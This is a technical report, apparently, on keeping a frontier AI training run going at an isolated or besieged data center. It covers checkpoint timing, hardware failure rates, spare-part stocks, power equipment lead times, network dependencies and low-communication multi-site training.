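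Automation helps most by speeding up recovery. Microsoft cut its average recovery time from 2.5 hours to under ten minutes, and the time to return a faulty server to service from 116 hours to 12. In the 504-GPU cluster, software that retried failed jobs about every 11 minutes got them running again in a third of cases, compared with an eighth for manual restarts. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without. Retries could not restart a job that needed 60 healthy servers when the cluster had fewer.

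### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work that the GPUs have to repeat after a restart, but each one takes time to save. Let δ be the time that training pauses for a save, T the time between saves and M the mean running time between failures. The pauses take up a share δ/T of the running time. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys T/2 of work once every M. The total share lost is

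δ/T + T/(2M),

which is smallest at

T = √(2 × δ × M).

This is the Young–Daly interval, at which the two losses are equal and add up to √(2δ/M).

On the 504-GPU cluster, each save paused training for about 18 seconds and failures came every 56.2 hours, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. The operators saved only every 134 minutes and lost 2.2% of the computing time. Saving every 45 minutes would have lost 1.3%, a small difference because failures were so rare.

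It matters at the reference site, where M is 30 minutes. A checkpoint for a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 24 terabytes if the software keeps 12 bytes for each parameter, including two running averages that guide the training. Writing this to central storage at 200 gigabytes a second takes two minutes. It is faster for each server to copy its share into its own main memory and another server's, which might take ten seconds, and then write it to storage while training continues. The second copy is necessary because the first is lost if the server fails.

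Each failure also costs the restart time R, during which nothing runs. Goodput is then roughly

(1 − √(2δ/M)) × M/(M + R).

| With a failure after every 30 minutes of running | Slow checkpoint (2 minutes) | Fast checkpoint (10 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checkpoints | 11 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Lost to saving and repeated work | 37% | 11% |
| Goodput with a 10-minute restart | 48% | 67% |
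| Goodput with a 3-minute restart | 58% | 81% |
| Days needed for 90 days of computing, 10-minute restart | 189 | 134 |
| Days needed for 90 days of computing, 3-minute restart | 156 | 111 |

The formula is approximate and overstates the loss somewhat when saving is slow. Even so, the same run takes a little under four months or more than six, depending on the checkpoint software. On diesel, the 78 extra days in the worst case would burn up to 70 million liters of fuel, though a little less in practice because GPUs draw less power while they wait. A better checkpoint system would be one of the cheapest ways to extend a bunker's endurance.

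The problem becomes much worse at 1 gigawatt, where a site with 667,000 GPUs of the same reliability would have a failure every four and a half minutes. Its goodput would be 44% with fast checkpoints and three-minute restarts. If restarts took ten minutes, goodput would fall to 23% and most of the site's fuel would go into restarting.

### Errors that nobody notices

Some faulty chips calculate wrongly without crashing, which engineers call silent data corruption. One wrong number can spread to every GPU in the next synchronization. The model may then get worse without any error message, or its numbers may grow until the calculation breaks down.

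In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors of this kind caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced all of them to seven servers out of about 4,000, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers identified the server that held those parameters and confirmed with diagnostic tools that it was faulty. Meta has since written a test that runs the same training steps on a server several times with all randomness switched off. If the resulting checkpoints differ, the server is calculating wrongly.

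Software mistakes can look the same. While training a model on its new accelerators, Microsoft found errors in several basic mathematical routines. In another case, the engineers set the model's starting values badly, and nobody noticed until training collapsed. Diagnosis took 14 days, and the failure wasted 15 days of training.

An undetected error also gets into the checkpoints, so restarting from the latest one brings it back. Operators need to keep older checkpoints from before the error. In the 504-GPU cluster, stored data grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly because of checkpoints. The reference site could not keep a 24-terabyte checkpoint every three minutes, but keeping one every three hours for 120 days would take 23 petabytes, which a site of this size could manage. Finding the cause of a silent error takes engineers who understand both the model and the machines, and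 a sealed site could not call them in.

### Training through a failure

The newest methods avoid stopping the whole run. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with several thousand GPUs and a complete copy of the model. The groups train on different data and combine their results after every step. If a GPU fails, only its group stops. After 60 seconds without a response, the other groups continue without that group, and the cluster loses 5 to 10% of its throughput until the group returns.

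The failed group replaces the bad server, restarts and copies the current state of the model directly from the healthy groups while they work on the next step. It has done no training in that step, so it contributes zeros to the combined result. It then applies the same update as the others, which makes its copy of the model match theirs, and takes part normally from then on. The healthy groups hardly have to wait. The cluster still writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, but needs it only if everything stops at once, as in a power failure.

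In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the time lost to each failure from ten minutes to three. With a failure every 18 minutes, Meta calculates that the share of effective training time rises from 44% to 80%. The 44% is the 8 minutes left of every 18 after a ten-minute restart. It doesn't count repeated work, so the old method would do even worse. Leaving out a group changes the amount of data in each step, which could harm the model. Meta found no significant effect on the model's final quality, but tested this with only 256 GPUs.

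Other methods deal with slow parts. Ferrero and colleagues propose a system that measures the speed of every connection during training and changes the order in which GPUs exchange data, so that less of it passes through a degraded link. In simulations, training ran up to five times as fast as with a fixed order. The physical test used only eight GPUs in two servers.

Reinforcement learning tolerates failures better than pretraining because many copies of the model attempt tasks separately. If a server running some of these copies fails, the software moves their work to a healthy server. Only a failure among the GPUs that update the model still forces a restart. During Beam's reinforcement learning on its largest deployment, software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures without human help.

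These methods reduce the time lost to each failure but not the number of parts that fail. A site that lost only three minutes per failure would still use up 7 to 16 GPUs a day, and its software could continue without them only while enough groups remained complete.

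## Spare parts, repair and running without repair

Technicians at the reference site would remove 7 to 16 dead GPUs every day, and in peacetime the manufacturer would replace them. Once deliveries stop, the site has only its own spares and whatever it can salvage from broken machines. Enough spare GPUs for a whole training run would fit on a few trucks and cost less than the fuel. Transformers and switchgear are harder to plan for, because losing one can stop the site and a replacement can take years to arrive.

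### The path of a failed server

A failed server goes to repair once a warm standby has replaced it in the run. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a study written partly at Meta, describes the usual procedure. Software tests the server and tries the common fixes. If they fail, a technician looks for the fault and may clean a connector, reseat a card or replace a part.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes operators of the Delta supercomputer working in much the same way. They let other jobs on the server finish, then reboot it and run a health check. A server that fails the check stays out of use until somebody replaces the GPU. A server was out of service for 0.3 hours on average, but in one case the wait and the reboot took 23 hours.

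Most failures don't require a new part. Cao and colleagues recorded 58 incidents in a year on their 128 second-hand GPUs, and resets or restarts fixed 50 of them. The other eight required replacing five processors, two network cards and one GPU. They report this as an annual failure rate of about 6.25%, or eight devices per 128 GPUs, but the replacement rate for GPUs alone was under 1%. The cluster had 32 processors, so it lost almost a sixth of them. These parts were old, but a site that stores only spare GPUs could easily run out of a cheaper part.

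Dead parts normally go back to the manufacturer, which tests them and sends replacements. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, points out that early in a system's life, one returned part may reveal a defect that affects every other part of its kind. A besieged site that cannot return parts loses this diagnosis as well as the replacement.

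| Step | What happens | Typical time | If deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Software finds the faulty server and removes it from the run | Minutes | Still possible |
| Automated repair | Software resets, reboots and tests the server | About 2 hours | Still possible |
| Manual repair | A technician cleans, reseats or exchanges parts | About 2 days | Possible while parts and technicians last |
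| Return to the manufacturer | The manufacturer tests the dead part and repairs or scraps it | Often weeks | Lost |
| Replacement | The manufacturer sends a new part | Often weeks | Lost, except from the site's own store |

Pattabiraman and colleagues use these two repair times as defaults in their simulations. They also assume that 40% of automated repairs and 20% of manual ones don't fix the fault, even though the server passes as fixed. Operators can keep a score for each server and retire those that fail too often. Some retirements are mistakes, and a site that can't buy another server has more reason to retest a suspect machine before retiring it.

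ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, removes suspect machines quickly without first identifying the faulty part. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Quick removal also suits a besieged site if technicians later test the removed machines and return the healthy ones to service.

### How many spares to store

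Suppose that parts fail independently and at a steady rate. The expected number of replacements is

D = annual replacement rate × number of parts × time in years.

For 100,000 GPUs at 6% a year over 90 days,

D = 0.06 × 100,000 × 90/365 ≈ 1,480.

A site that stored exactly 1,480 GPUs would run out about half the time. The actual number varies around D with a standard deviation of √D, so planners add a margin:

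stock = D + z × √D.

The factor z sets how sure they want to be. For 99% confidence it is 2.33, and the stock is

1,480 + 2.33 × 38.5 ≈ 1,570 GPUs.

| Time without deliveries | Expected at 2.5% a year | Stock for 99% | Expected at 6% a year | Stock for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 205 | 240 | 490 | 545 |
| 90 days | 620 | 675 | 1,480 | 1,570 |
| 120 days | 820 | 890 | 1,970 | 2,080 |
| 365 days | 2,500 | 2,620 | 6,000 | 6,180 |

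When supply is interrupted but not cut off, the time in the formula is the longest gap between deliveries.

The margin for bad luck is only 90 GPUs in the 90-day example, while the difference between a true rate of 2.5% and one of 6% is about 900. Good records of its own replacements before a siege could therefore save a site far more spares than any refinement of the formula would. The 1,570 GPUs would cost $29 million at $18,500 each, the price Cao and colleagues give for a second-hand H100 in 2026.

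Parts with few expected failures need a proportionally larger margin of spares. About 30 of the site's roughly 5,000 switches fail each year, so the expected number in 90 days is 7.4, but a 99% chance of having enough spares requires 14. That is a margin of about 90% over expected failures, compared with 6% for GPUs.

Each stock also gives 99% confidence for only one kind of part. If a site depends on 50 kinds, each with a 99% stock, the chance that none runs out is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60%. To be 99% sure that none of the 50 runs out, the site needs z = 3.54 for each. This raises the GPU stock by fewer than 50, to about 1,620, so the extra safety adds proportionally little to the stock of common parts.

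### Whole trays

Technicians can't always replace a single GPU. In an H100 server, eight GPUs sit on one large circuit board, and the manufacturer may supply only the complete board. In Nvidia's newer 72-GPU racks, technicians pull out a tray of four GPUs. According to Prabhudev and Ketkar's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, faults in these racks can affect several connected trays at once, so operators may have to manage those trays together.

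If each dead GPU required replacing a whole board of eight, the 90-day stock would be 1,570 boards, or 12,560 GPUs, an eighth of the cluster. With trays of four, it would be 6,280 GPUs.

A workshop that can move GPUs between boards avoids most of this. Each board removed from service still has seven healthy GPUs, and a technician can replace the dead one and put the board back on the shelf. If this takes five days, about 80 boards are in the workshop at any time. By the same formula, about 100 spare boards in addition to the 1,570 loose GPUs would be enough. The workshop needs the right tools, fresh thermal material for between the chip and cold plate, and the manufacturer's test software.

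### Failures that come together

The formula breaks down when one cause destroys many parts. Turyshev lists a defective production lot, contaminated coolant and faulty firmware, the software built into a device. The number of replacements is then

D = D₀ + B × K,

where D₀ counts the independent failures, K is the number of parts the shared event destroys, and B is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

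If there is a 2% chance that dirty coolant ruins 5,000 GPUs within the 90 days, the expected number of replacements rises by only 100, but a site that wants to be 99% sure of having enough spares needs about 6,500 instead of 1,570. Turyshev recommends the ordinary stock plus one complete set of parts for every shared failure that the site can't work around. For 5,000 GPUs, it would be cheaper to divide the cooling system into many separate loops than to stock a full set of spares, because contamination in one loop would then reach only a few hundred GPUs.

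Meta had a shared failure of this type in its 32,000-GPU job. Salpekar and colleagues report that a firmware bug switched solid-state drives to read-only mode. Meta's software found and removed the affected servers. Spare drives with the same firmware would have failed in the same way, so a site should buy spares from different production lots and record their firmware versions. Turyshev would not count a spare of unknown configuration as available.

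Spare GPUs installed in running servers can do useful work until they are needed and then take over at once, and their faults show up before anyone depends on them. But they share coolant and power with the rest of the cluster. Parts in a separate storeroom are safe from a coolant accident, though a few will not work when technicians install them.

### What Meta's simulator adds

The formula covers parts that fail permanently, but a site also needs extra servers to replace those temporarily away for repair. The program AIReSim simulates a long training job event by event, with servers failing, going to repair and coming back. Pattabiraman and colleagues used it to find how many extra servers a job on 4,096 servers needs.

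The servers belong to two pools. Those in the working pool are switched on and reserved for the job, and 16 of them are warm standbys. The spare pool contains 200 servers that do other work until the job needs them. Moving a server from the spare pool to the working pool takes 20 minutes because its current task has to stop. If both pools are empty, training waits until a server comes back from repair.

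By default, an ordinary server fails once every 100 days and 15% of the servers fail five times as often. This is roughly four times the rate in the Llama 3 run. The simulations then varied one setting at a time, together with the size of the working pool:

| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Restart after a failure | 20 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |
| Waiting time for a server from the spare pool | 20 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |
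| Automated repair | 2 hours | 1 to 3 hours |
| Manual repair | 2 days | 1 to 3 days |
| Warm standbys | 16 | 4 to 32 |
| Share of failure-prone servers | 15% | 10 to 20% |
| Servers in the working pool | 4,160 | 4,112 to 4,192 |

Only restart time and waiting time noticeably affected how long training took. Pattabiraman and colleagues conclude that 32 extra servers are enough, although the pool size they recommend, 4,160, is 64 above the minimum. The reserve is therefore 0.8 to 1.6% of the job. The settings are hypothetical and do not describe Meta's clusters, but the researchers checked the simulator against Meta's internal failure data. They warn that the result may not hold for other systems.

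So few spare servers are enough because the reserve has to cover only the servers under repair, roughly 30 at any time. At the default rates, at most 66 servers fail per day. About a fifth of them spend two days in manual repair, so about 26 are there at any time. Another four or five are in automated repair, and the rest are already back at work.

A besieged site can't rely on repairing failed servers once it runs out of parts. In a cluster of 12,500 servers, a reserve of about 0.8% to 1.6% is 100 to 195 machines. If each dead GPU put a server out of action for good, that reserve would last between six days and four weeks.

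Other estimates of the reserve are much higher. Prabhudev and Ketkar, who work on the cloud service of Google, which sells reliability as a reason to rent its machines, write that companies can end up buying 10 to 20% more hardware than they need. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs and found that it needed 20% extra if each recovery took 40 minutes and 5% if it took five minutes. Their assumed 1% chance of a GPU failure per hour comes from logs that include many errors a reset can clear. If commercial operators do hold 10%, a besieged site with the same buffer would have 10,000 extra GPUs. With 6% of chips dying each year, that would be enough to replace every dead one for 20 months.

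### Running with no replacements

A cluster that can't replace anything shrinks slowly. With an annual replacement rate r, the share of GPUs still working after t years is

e^(−r × t).

Without repair, a cluster that loses 6% of its capacity a year would have 98% left after 120 days and 94% after a year. At 2.5% a year, it would have 97.5% left after a year. At the higher rate, a training run planned for 120 days would take about one day longer, and one planned for a year about 11 days longer.

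These figures assume that every healthy GPU can go on working when its neighbor dies. If one dead GPU takes a whole group of g GPUs out of the run, the share of complete groups is only e^(−g × r × t). At 6% a year:

| What drops out when one GPU dies | Still working after 120 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU alone | 98% | 94% |
| A server with 8 GPUs | 85% | 62% |
| A rack with 72 GPUs | 24% | 1% |

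The last row is a worst case, because software can run such a rack with some GPUs missing. The server row is realistic for a site where nobody moves parts.

Cannibalizing, or moving parts from one broken machine to another, brings the site back to the first row. After 120 days, about 1,950 GPUs have failed in about 1,820 different servers. If technicians strip 244 of these servers, they get around 1,700 healthy GPUs, enough to repair all the others. The site then runs 98% of its servers instead of 85%. Technicians have to move about 14 GPUs a day to do this. The stripped servers also supply 488 processors, along with memory, network cards and power supplies.

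Turyshev expects operators in orbit to start cannibalizing hardware for parts even at modest scale, because it needs little equipment. Cold plates, enclosures, connectors and optical modules are easy to reuse. Repairing a chip is much harder, and no data center could do it on site. Moving any part can bend pins, dirty fiber or make a coolant connection leak.

Training software can also adapt to the smaller cluster. Meta's method of training through a failure divides the GPUs into 10 to 20 groups, each of which needs all its GPUs. If the reference site had 20 groups of 5,000, the operators could break up one group and use its servers as spares for the other 19. They would lose 5% of the site's computing power and gain enough GPUs to replace ten months of failures at a rate of 6% a year.

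Other methods continue training on the remaining servers. In *MeCeFO* (2025), a neighboring server takes over a failed server's work in addition to its own, using shortcuts that save memory and computation. *ElasWave* (2025) describes a system that redistributes the work whenever servers fail, slow down or return, and keeps a snapshot of the training state in memory at every step. The system is meant to reach the same result as if no server had failed. A site that shrinks by 2% in four months needs only a little of this flexibility, as long as the software can restart with a slightly different number of servers.

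Redundant computing suits a siege less well. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has groups of GPUs process some of each other's data, so that the combined result is complete even when servers fail. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, training took 40 to 50% less time than with plain duplication, but the method still needs two to three times the computation. A 90-day run would use 180 to 270 days' worth of computing, whereas the reference site would finish it in 111 days with fast checkpoints and three-minute restarts.

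### Parts that stop the whole site

Losing 2,000 GPUs in four months would hardly slow the run, but losing one main transformer could end it. Grid power reaches the computers through large transformers, which lower the voltage, and switchgear, the cabinets of heavy switches and breakers that route current and cut it off during a fault. A site with its own power plant may need step-up transformers, which raise the generators' voltage for distribution.

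| Part | Waiting time for a new one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*, second quarter of 2025 |
| Power transformer | 128 weeks | Same survey |
| Generator step-up transformer | 143 weeks | Same survey |
| Largest transformers | Up to 4 years | PwC analysts, cited by pv magazine USA (2026) |

The first three are averages. They vary with size, voltage and manufacturer, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. Demand for generator step-up transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025. In 2025 the United States was about 30% short of the power transformers it needed, according to Power Magazine. One American company makes the special steel for transformer cores.

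Generating power on site doesn't avoid the problem. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* found that off-grid projects need many of the same parts as projects on the grid. In 2025 the supply chains for generation equipment generally appeared more vulnerable than those for transmission equipment, because fewer companies dominate the generation market.

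The spare-stock formula is little help with such parts. Suppose the reference site has four main transformers, any three of which can carry the full load, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a year. The chance that one fails during a 120-day run is 1.3%, and the chance that two fail is below 0.01%. The formula gives a stock of about 0.3 transformers, which in practice means one, and the fourth transformer already fills that role. The remaining risk is that one event destroys several, as when both transformers at a Meta substation overheated. Separate rooms with fire walls between them reduce that risk more than a fifth transformer in the same yard would.

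Wood Mackenzie's figures don't cover coolant pumps, core switches or control boards. These parts normally take weeks or months to arrive, which is already a large part of a training run. Mechanics can rebuild a pump if they have seals, bearings and a spare motor. Core switches, which connect the parts of the network, are few enough that the site can keep several spares with their settings loaded. Control boards for pumps, generators and power supplies are harder to replace, because often only one company makes a board that fits. But they are small and mostly cheap compared with the equipment they control, so the site can buy several of each before a siege.

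### A sealed data center on the seabed

Microsoft has tested what happens to servers that nobody can reach. In Project Natick, its engineers put 12 racks with 864 servers into a steel cylinder about 12 meters long, filled it with dry nitrogen and lowered it 36 meters to the seabed off the Orkney Islands in 2018. A cable from the shore supplied power and data, and fans and seawater pipes removed the heat. Microsoft raised the cylinder in the summer of 2020.

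DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* puts the number of servers under water slightly lower, at 855, of which six failed in 25 months. In a comparison group on land, eight of 135 servers failed. The failure rate was 0.7% under water and 5.9% on land, which roughly matches the one-eighth that Microsoft reported. The ratio is uncertain because so few servers failed, and a simple statistical estimate puts the rate on land between 3 and 24 times the rate under water.

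Microsoft's researchers thought the two main reasons were that nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does and that no people were there to bump into the equipment. They did not test the two separately. A bunker could fill its server halls with nitrogen too, but technicians would need breathing equipment to enter, and every repair would take longer.

The result applies only partly to AI training. The cylinder contained ordinary processors and some programmable chips but no GPUs. It drew 240 kilowatts, or 0.28 kilowatts per server, compared with 12 for a server at the reference site. Microsoft's servers also worked independently, unlike those in a training run, so operators could switch off a failed one and leave it until they replaced all the servers, which they planned to do about every five years.

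Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who ran the company's data centers, told DCD that "it worked". Teague and colleagues write that many observers attribute the decision to the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware.

For a training run on 100,000 GPUs under water, Teague and colleagues expect the network to be a bigger obstacle than power or cooling. A cluster of 8,192 GPUs typically needs 292 switches, and every cable has to be in the right place. Copper cables reach about three meters and common optical cables about 50, so the racks have to stand close together. Upkeep is the hardest part. Somebody has to reseat transceivers, clean fiber ends and replace dead links, and nitrogen doesn't prevent the faults that make this work necessary. They conclude that a state could use many extra links and spare servers instead, but only at great cost and with long delays.

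The argument depends on how many network faults need someone on site to fix them. At the rates used for the reference site, between 145 and 560 transceivers would fail in 120 days. Even if each failure took a whole server out of the run, the run would lose 1 to 4.5% of its servers, which an operator could cover with spares. Flapping links are far more common, but a network like OpenAI's can leave most of them in service, so part of the obstacle to running without repair may already be gone. The exception is a transceiver on a server's own network card, which nobody could clean in a cluster on the seabed.

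A bunker has an advantage over a capsule because people inside it can do this work. They need only the spare parts and cleaning supplies, which are small.

### A data center in orbit

Turyshev's study is the most detailed plan for keeping a data center supplied when every part has to come by rocket. Its results are calculated for a system that nobody has built, and Turyshev says they show how costs depend on the assumptions and are not forecasts.

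The example is a 1-megawatt cluster with 200 exchangeable computer units, called cartridges, of 5 kilowatts each. It loses 24 cartridges a year, or 12%, and supplies arrive every six months. The expected number of replacements between deliveries is 12, and the formula gives a stock of 21, weighing about 525 kilograms. Larger clusters need less stock per megawatt, because random variation evens out:

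| Size of the cluster | Spare cartridges per megawatt |
|---|---|
| 1 MW | 525 kg |
| 10 MW | 365 kg |
| 100 MW | 320 kg |
| Very large | About 300 kg |

At 150 megawatts, the reference site already has nearly all of this advantage, so it would gain little from sharing a store with another site.

Turyshev divides spare parts among three levels. Each service area keeps about 30 days of the parts that fail most often. A central warehouse in orbit holds six to twelve months of common parts and at least one of each rare but essential part. The rest stays on Earth. A besieged site can copy the first two levels but can't get parts from the third.

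Most of the work on the cluster in orbit would be planned upgrades, with 323 to 349 per megawatt per year, compared with about 70 replacements of failed or worn-out parts. A site under siege can postpone the upgrades. At 70 replacements per megawatt per year, the reference site would each day need about 29 replacements of all kinds, including pumps and power modules, which is reasonably consistent with its 7 to 16 dead GPUs.

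Turyshev estimates that random replacements would weigh 1.3 to 2 tonnes per megawatt per year, or 195 to 300 tonnes a year for the reference site. Equipment for a building on land would weigh somewhat different amounts, but the site's diesel generators burn 760 tonnes of fuel a day, so a year's parts would weigh less than half a day's fuel.

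## Fiber links: what a run must send and receive

A training run stops if the cluster's internal network fails, but a well-prepared site can go for months without most of the traffic on its external links, which are mostly fiber.

The inner network also has far more capacity. Each H100 at the reference site has a 400 Gbit/s network port, so together the ports can carry 40 million Gbit/s. If the site lost its fiber, it might still have a 200 Mbit/s satellite link, which carries one two-thousandth as much as a single port.

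### What crosses the boundary

| Traffic | Direction | Approximate size | How a site can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | In | 400 terabytes (TB) for 100 trillion tokens | Store it before the run |
| Code, drivers and firmware | In | A few TB | Keep a full copy and stop updating |
| License and identity checks | Both | Almost nothing | Run license and login servers on site |
| Commands from remote operators | In | Almost nothing | House the operators inside |
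| Backup checkpoints | Out | 24 TB each | Keep copies in separate halls |
| Finished model | Out | 2 TB | Use it on site or carry it out |
| Tools and graders for reinforcement learning | Both | Varies | Use local substitutes where they exist |

Training data is the largest item coming in, but text is compact. Models read it as tokens, short pieces of words that take up about 4 bytes each. The 400 TB in the table would fit on fourteen large hard drives, and the old checkpoints the site would keep need almost 60 times as much space. Many runs need less data. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters that will train for about three months on 18 trillion tokens, or 72 TB. A site with no stored data could download that much during the run over a 74 Mbit/s connection. Images and video take up far more room, so a model that learns from video might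 need many petabytes.

Losing some of the smallest items a run sends or receives could stop the site, much as a lack of engine oil stopped generators in Gaza. A program may not start if it can't renew its license online, and technicians may not be able to log in if the login service runs in a distant cloud. Websites and many servers prove their identity with digital certificates that expire. Since March 2026, industry rules have limited new public certificates to 200 days, shorter than the longest sensible training run. A site can issue its own certificates, buy licenses that outlast the siege and keep its own clock. The surest check is to unplug the fiber for two weeks in peacetime and see what stops working.

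### What a site cannot store

Reinforcement learning is harder to isolate than pretraining because the model learns by interacting with an environment, parts of which may be outside the site. Compilers, software tests and proof checkers run on local processors, and another model can score the attempts on some of the GPUs if the developer has that model's parameters. Some developers instead use a scoring model that another company offers only over the internet. If the connection were cut, they would have to switch to a model they can store on site.

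A model can search a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. One monthly crawl by the nonprofit Common Crawl covers two to three billion pages and takes up roughly 100 TB compressed. But stored pages don't respond to clicks or typing, so a model learning to book flights or shop online needs working imitations of such sites that engineers have built beforehand. Human raters and laboratory experiments are even harder to replace.

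Developers can also generate the attempts at other sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that this work is easier to split up than pretraining. If other sites did half the computing, a reference site that lost its links would take about twice as long to finish this stage.

Research at other sites matters little to a run whose recipe is fixed, but it can improve the next one. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a cluster isolated for 120 days misses a 1.4-fold gain. If they improve ten times as fast, as they might once AI systems do the research, the missed gain is 37-fold, unless those systems run inside the besieged cluster.

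### One run on several sites

A government could spread a run over several hardened sites so that losing one would not end the run. Companies already train across sites because few places can supply enough power. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centers, and OpenAI has confirmed doing so for GPT-4.5, according to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*. Microsoft has linked its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber. The sites are about 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*.

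Each site usually has its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their results after every step. Splitting one copy between distant sites is much harder, because the GPUs that share a copy exchange data at every layer of the model. Nvidia gives each GPU in its GB300 racks 1.8 terabytes a second for this traffic, 18 times the bandwidth of its connection beyond the rack.

If the software sends 2 bytes (16 bits) for each parameter, combining the results takes about

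signal delay + 16 bits × number of parameters ÷ bandwidth.

A 32 Tbit/s link can transfer 16 bits for each parameter of a 2-trillion-parameter model in one second. That is 5% of the 20 seconds an ordinary step took on Meta's cluster of about 100,000 GPUs. A single pair of fibers can carry about 51 Tbit/s, so capacity is not a serious obstacle at this size.

Epoch AI analyzed a much larger case, in which 4,800 kilometers of cable connect 23 sites that draw 10 gigawatts in total. Training a model with 72 trillion parameters in five-second steps would need 6,000 Tbit/s between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would still cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Even so, Epoch AI expects developers to prefer a single campus as long as they can power one, partly because long links add points of failure.

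When one site drops out of such a run, all the others stop. Operators can restart the run from a checkpoint on the remaining sites, at half speed if it used two equal sites. Each site needs its own recent checkpoint, because operators cannot fetch one from a bunker that has lost its link.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Sites can also combine their results less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. All sites start from the same parameters θ, and each trains its own copy for H steps. If θₘ is the copy at site m and there are M sites, the average change is

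Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ).

The software treats Δ as the result of one large training step, applies it to θ and sends the new θ to all sites. With H = 24 and a transfer that runs while the sites compute, the 2-trillion-parameter model would need about 67 Gbit/s per site in each direction, instead of 32,000.

DiLoCo still made every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which Google published in April 2026, describes a version that removes this wait. A central program called the syncer merges the updates that have arrived and gives a missing site a weight of zero, so the other sites continue. A site that returns after a long failure copies the current model from another site. With eight equal sites, losing one removes about an eighth of the computing power.

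The tests so far cover much smaller models than a frontier run:

| Method | Largest test | Link | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCoX (2025) | 107 billion parameters, 4,000 steps | 1 Gbit/s, simulated | Training error 7.7% higher than with conventional training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion parameters, four US regions | 2 to 5 Gbit/s | 64.1% average accuracy against 64.4%, in separate tests |
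| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion parameters, about 17 participants at a time | Ordinary internet | Close to Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on other data |

The DiLoCoX figures come from 0G, an AI company, which calls the run a proof of concept. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google's method needed 0.84 Gbit/s in a simulation of eight data centers, against 198 Gbit/s for conventional training. It also reports 88% goodput when chips fail very often, against 27% for a conventional run that stops whenever a chip fails. The technical paper also tests a conventional run that continues with fewer chips, which reached 58%.

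The loss of quality seems small, but the evidence is mixed. After further training, a Decoupled DiLoCo model with 5 billion parameters scored lower than its conventional counterpart on a knowledge test (18.6% against 21.4%) but higher on math problems (35.4% against 23.8%). Differences that large in both directions suggest noise. Acker and colleagues (2025) found their variant of DiLoCo worse than conventional training, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites work in which such methods did better as models grew.

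The Covenant-72B run is the closest to what a besieged site would face, because participants came and went over ordinary internet connections. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant trained for 20 minutes and then sent an update compressed to less than 1/146 of its full size. The paper reports that each exchange took 70 seconds with download speeds of up to 500 Mbit/s. These figures are inconsistent, because each participant had to download up to 19 updates of about 2 gigabytes, which takes ten minutes at that speed. The speed may have been meant in megabytes per second, in which case the links were eight times as fast.

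At the same compression, an update for a model with 2 trillion parameters is about 55 gigabytes. Sending it over a 200 Mbit/s satellite link takes 37 minutes, about as long as 110 training steps. Lidin and colleagues say that exchanging updates only every 100 steps, as an earlier project did, lowers quality. Two sites could just about share a frontier run by satellite, if the compression also works on a model 28 times as large. The Covenant run used fewer than 200 GPUs at a time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that such training is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that its developers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. A government that owns several large sites wouldn't have that problem.

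The syncer is a weakness in a siege because the run needs it even when individual sites drop out. It should not run only at the site most likely to lose its links. In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), the sites instead exchange small selections of parameters directly with one another, and training keeps its speed when a link slows temporarily.

A besieged site might also lose its fiber but keep its power and go on training alone. Google's recovery procedure is meant for sites whose chips have failed. If operators used it after weeks of isolation, it would overwrite the site's copy of the model and discard the training done in that time.

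### How often fiber breaks

Long cables break regularly even in peacetime, mostly because someone digs through them. *Transition-Aware Routing in Hybrid Hollow-Core/Single-Mode Fiber Networks* (2026) cites older field data of 4.39 cuts a year for every 1,000 miles of cable and 12 hours for a repair. At those rates, a 700-mile cable like the one between Wisconsin and Atlanta would be cut about three times a year, or once during a 120-day run, and would be out of service for 37 hours a year. If a second such cable failed independently, both would be down at once for about nine minutes a year.

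The rate may be higher now. American communications companies recorded 18,327 attacks on their infrastructure in 2025, mostly theft and vandalism, according to the industry association NCTA. That was 59% more than the year before.

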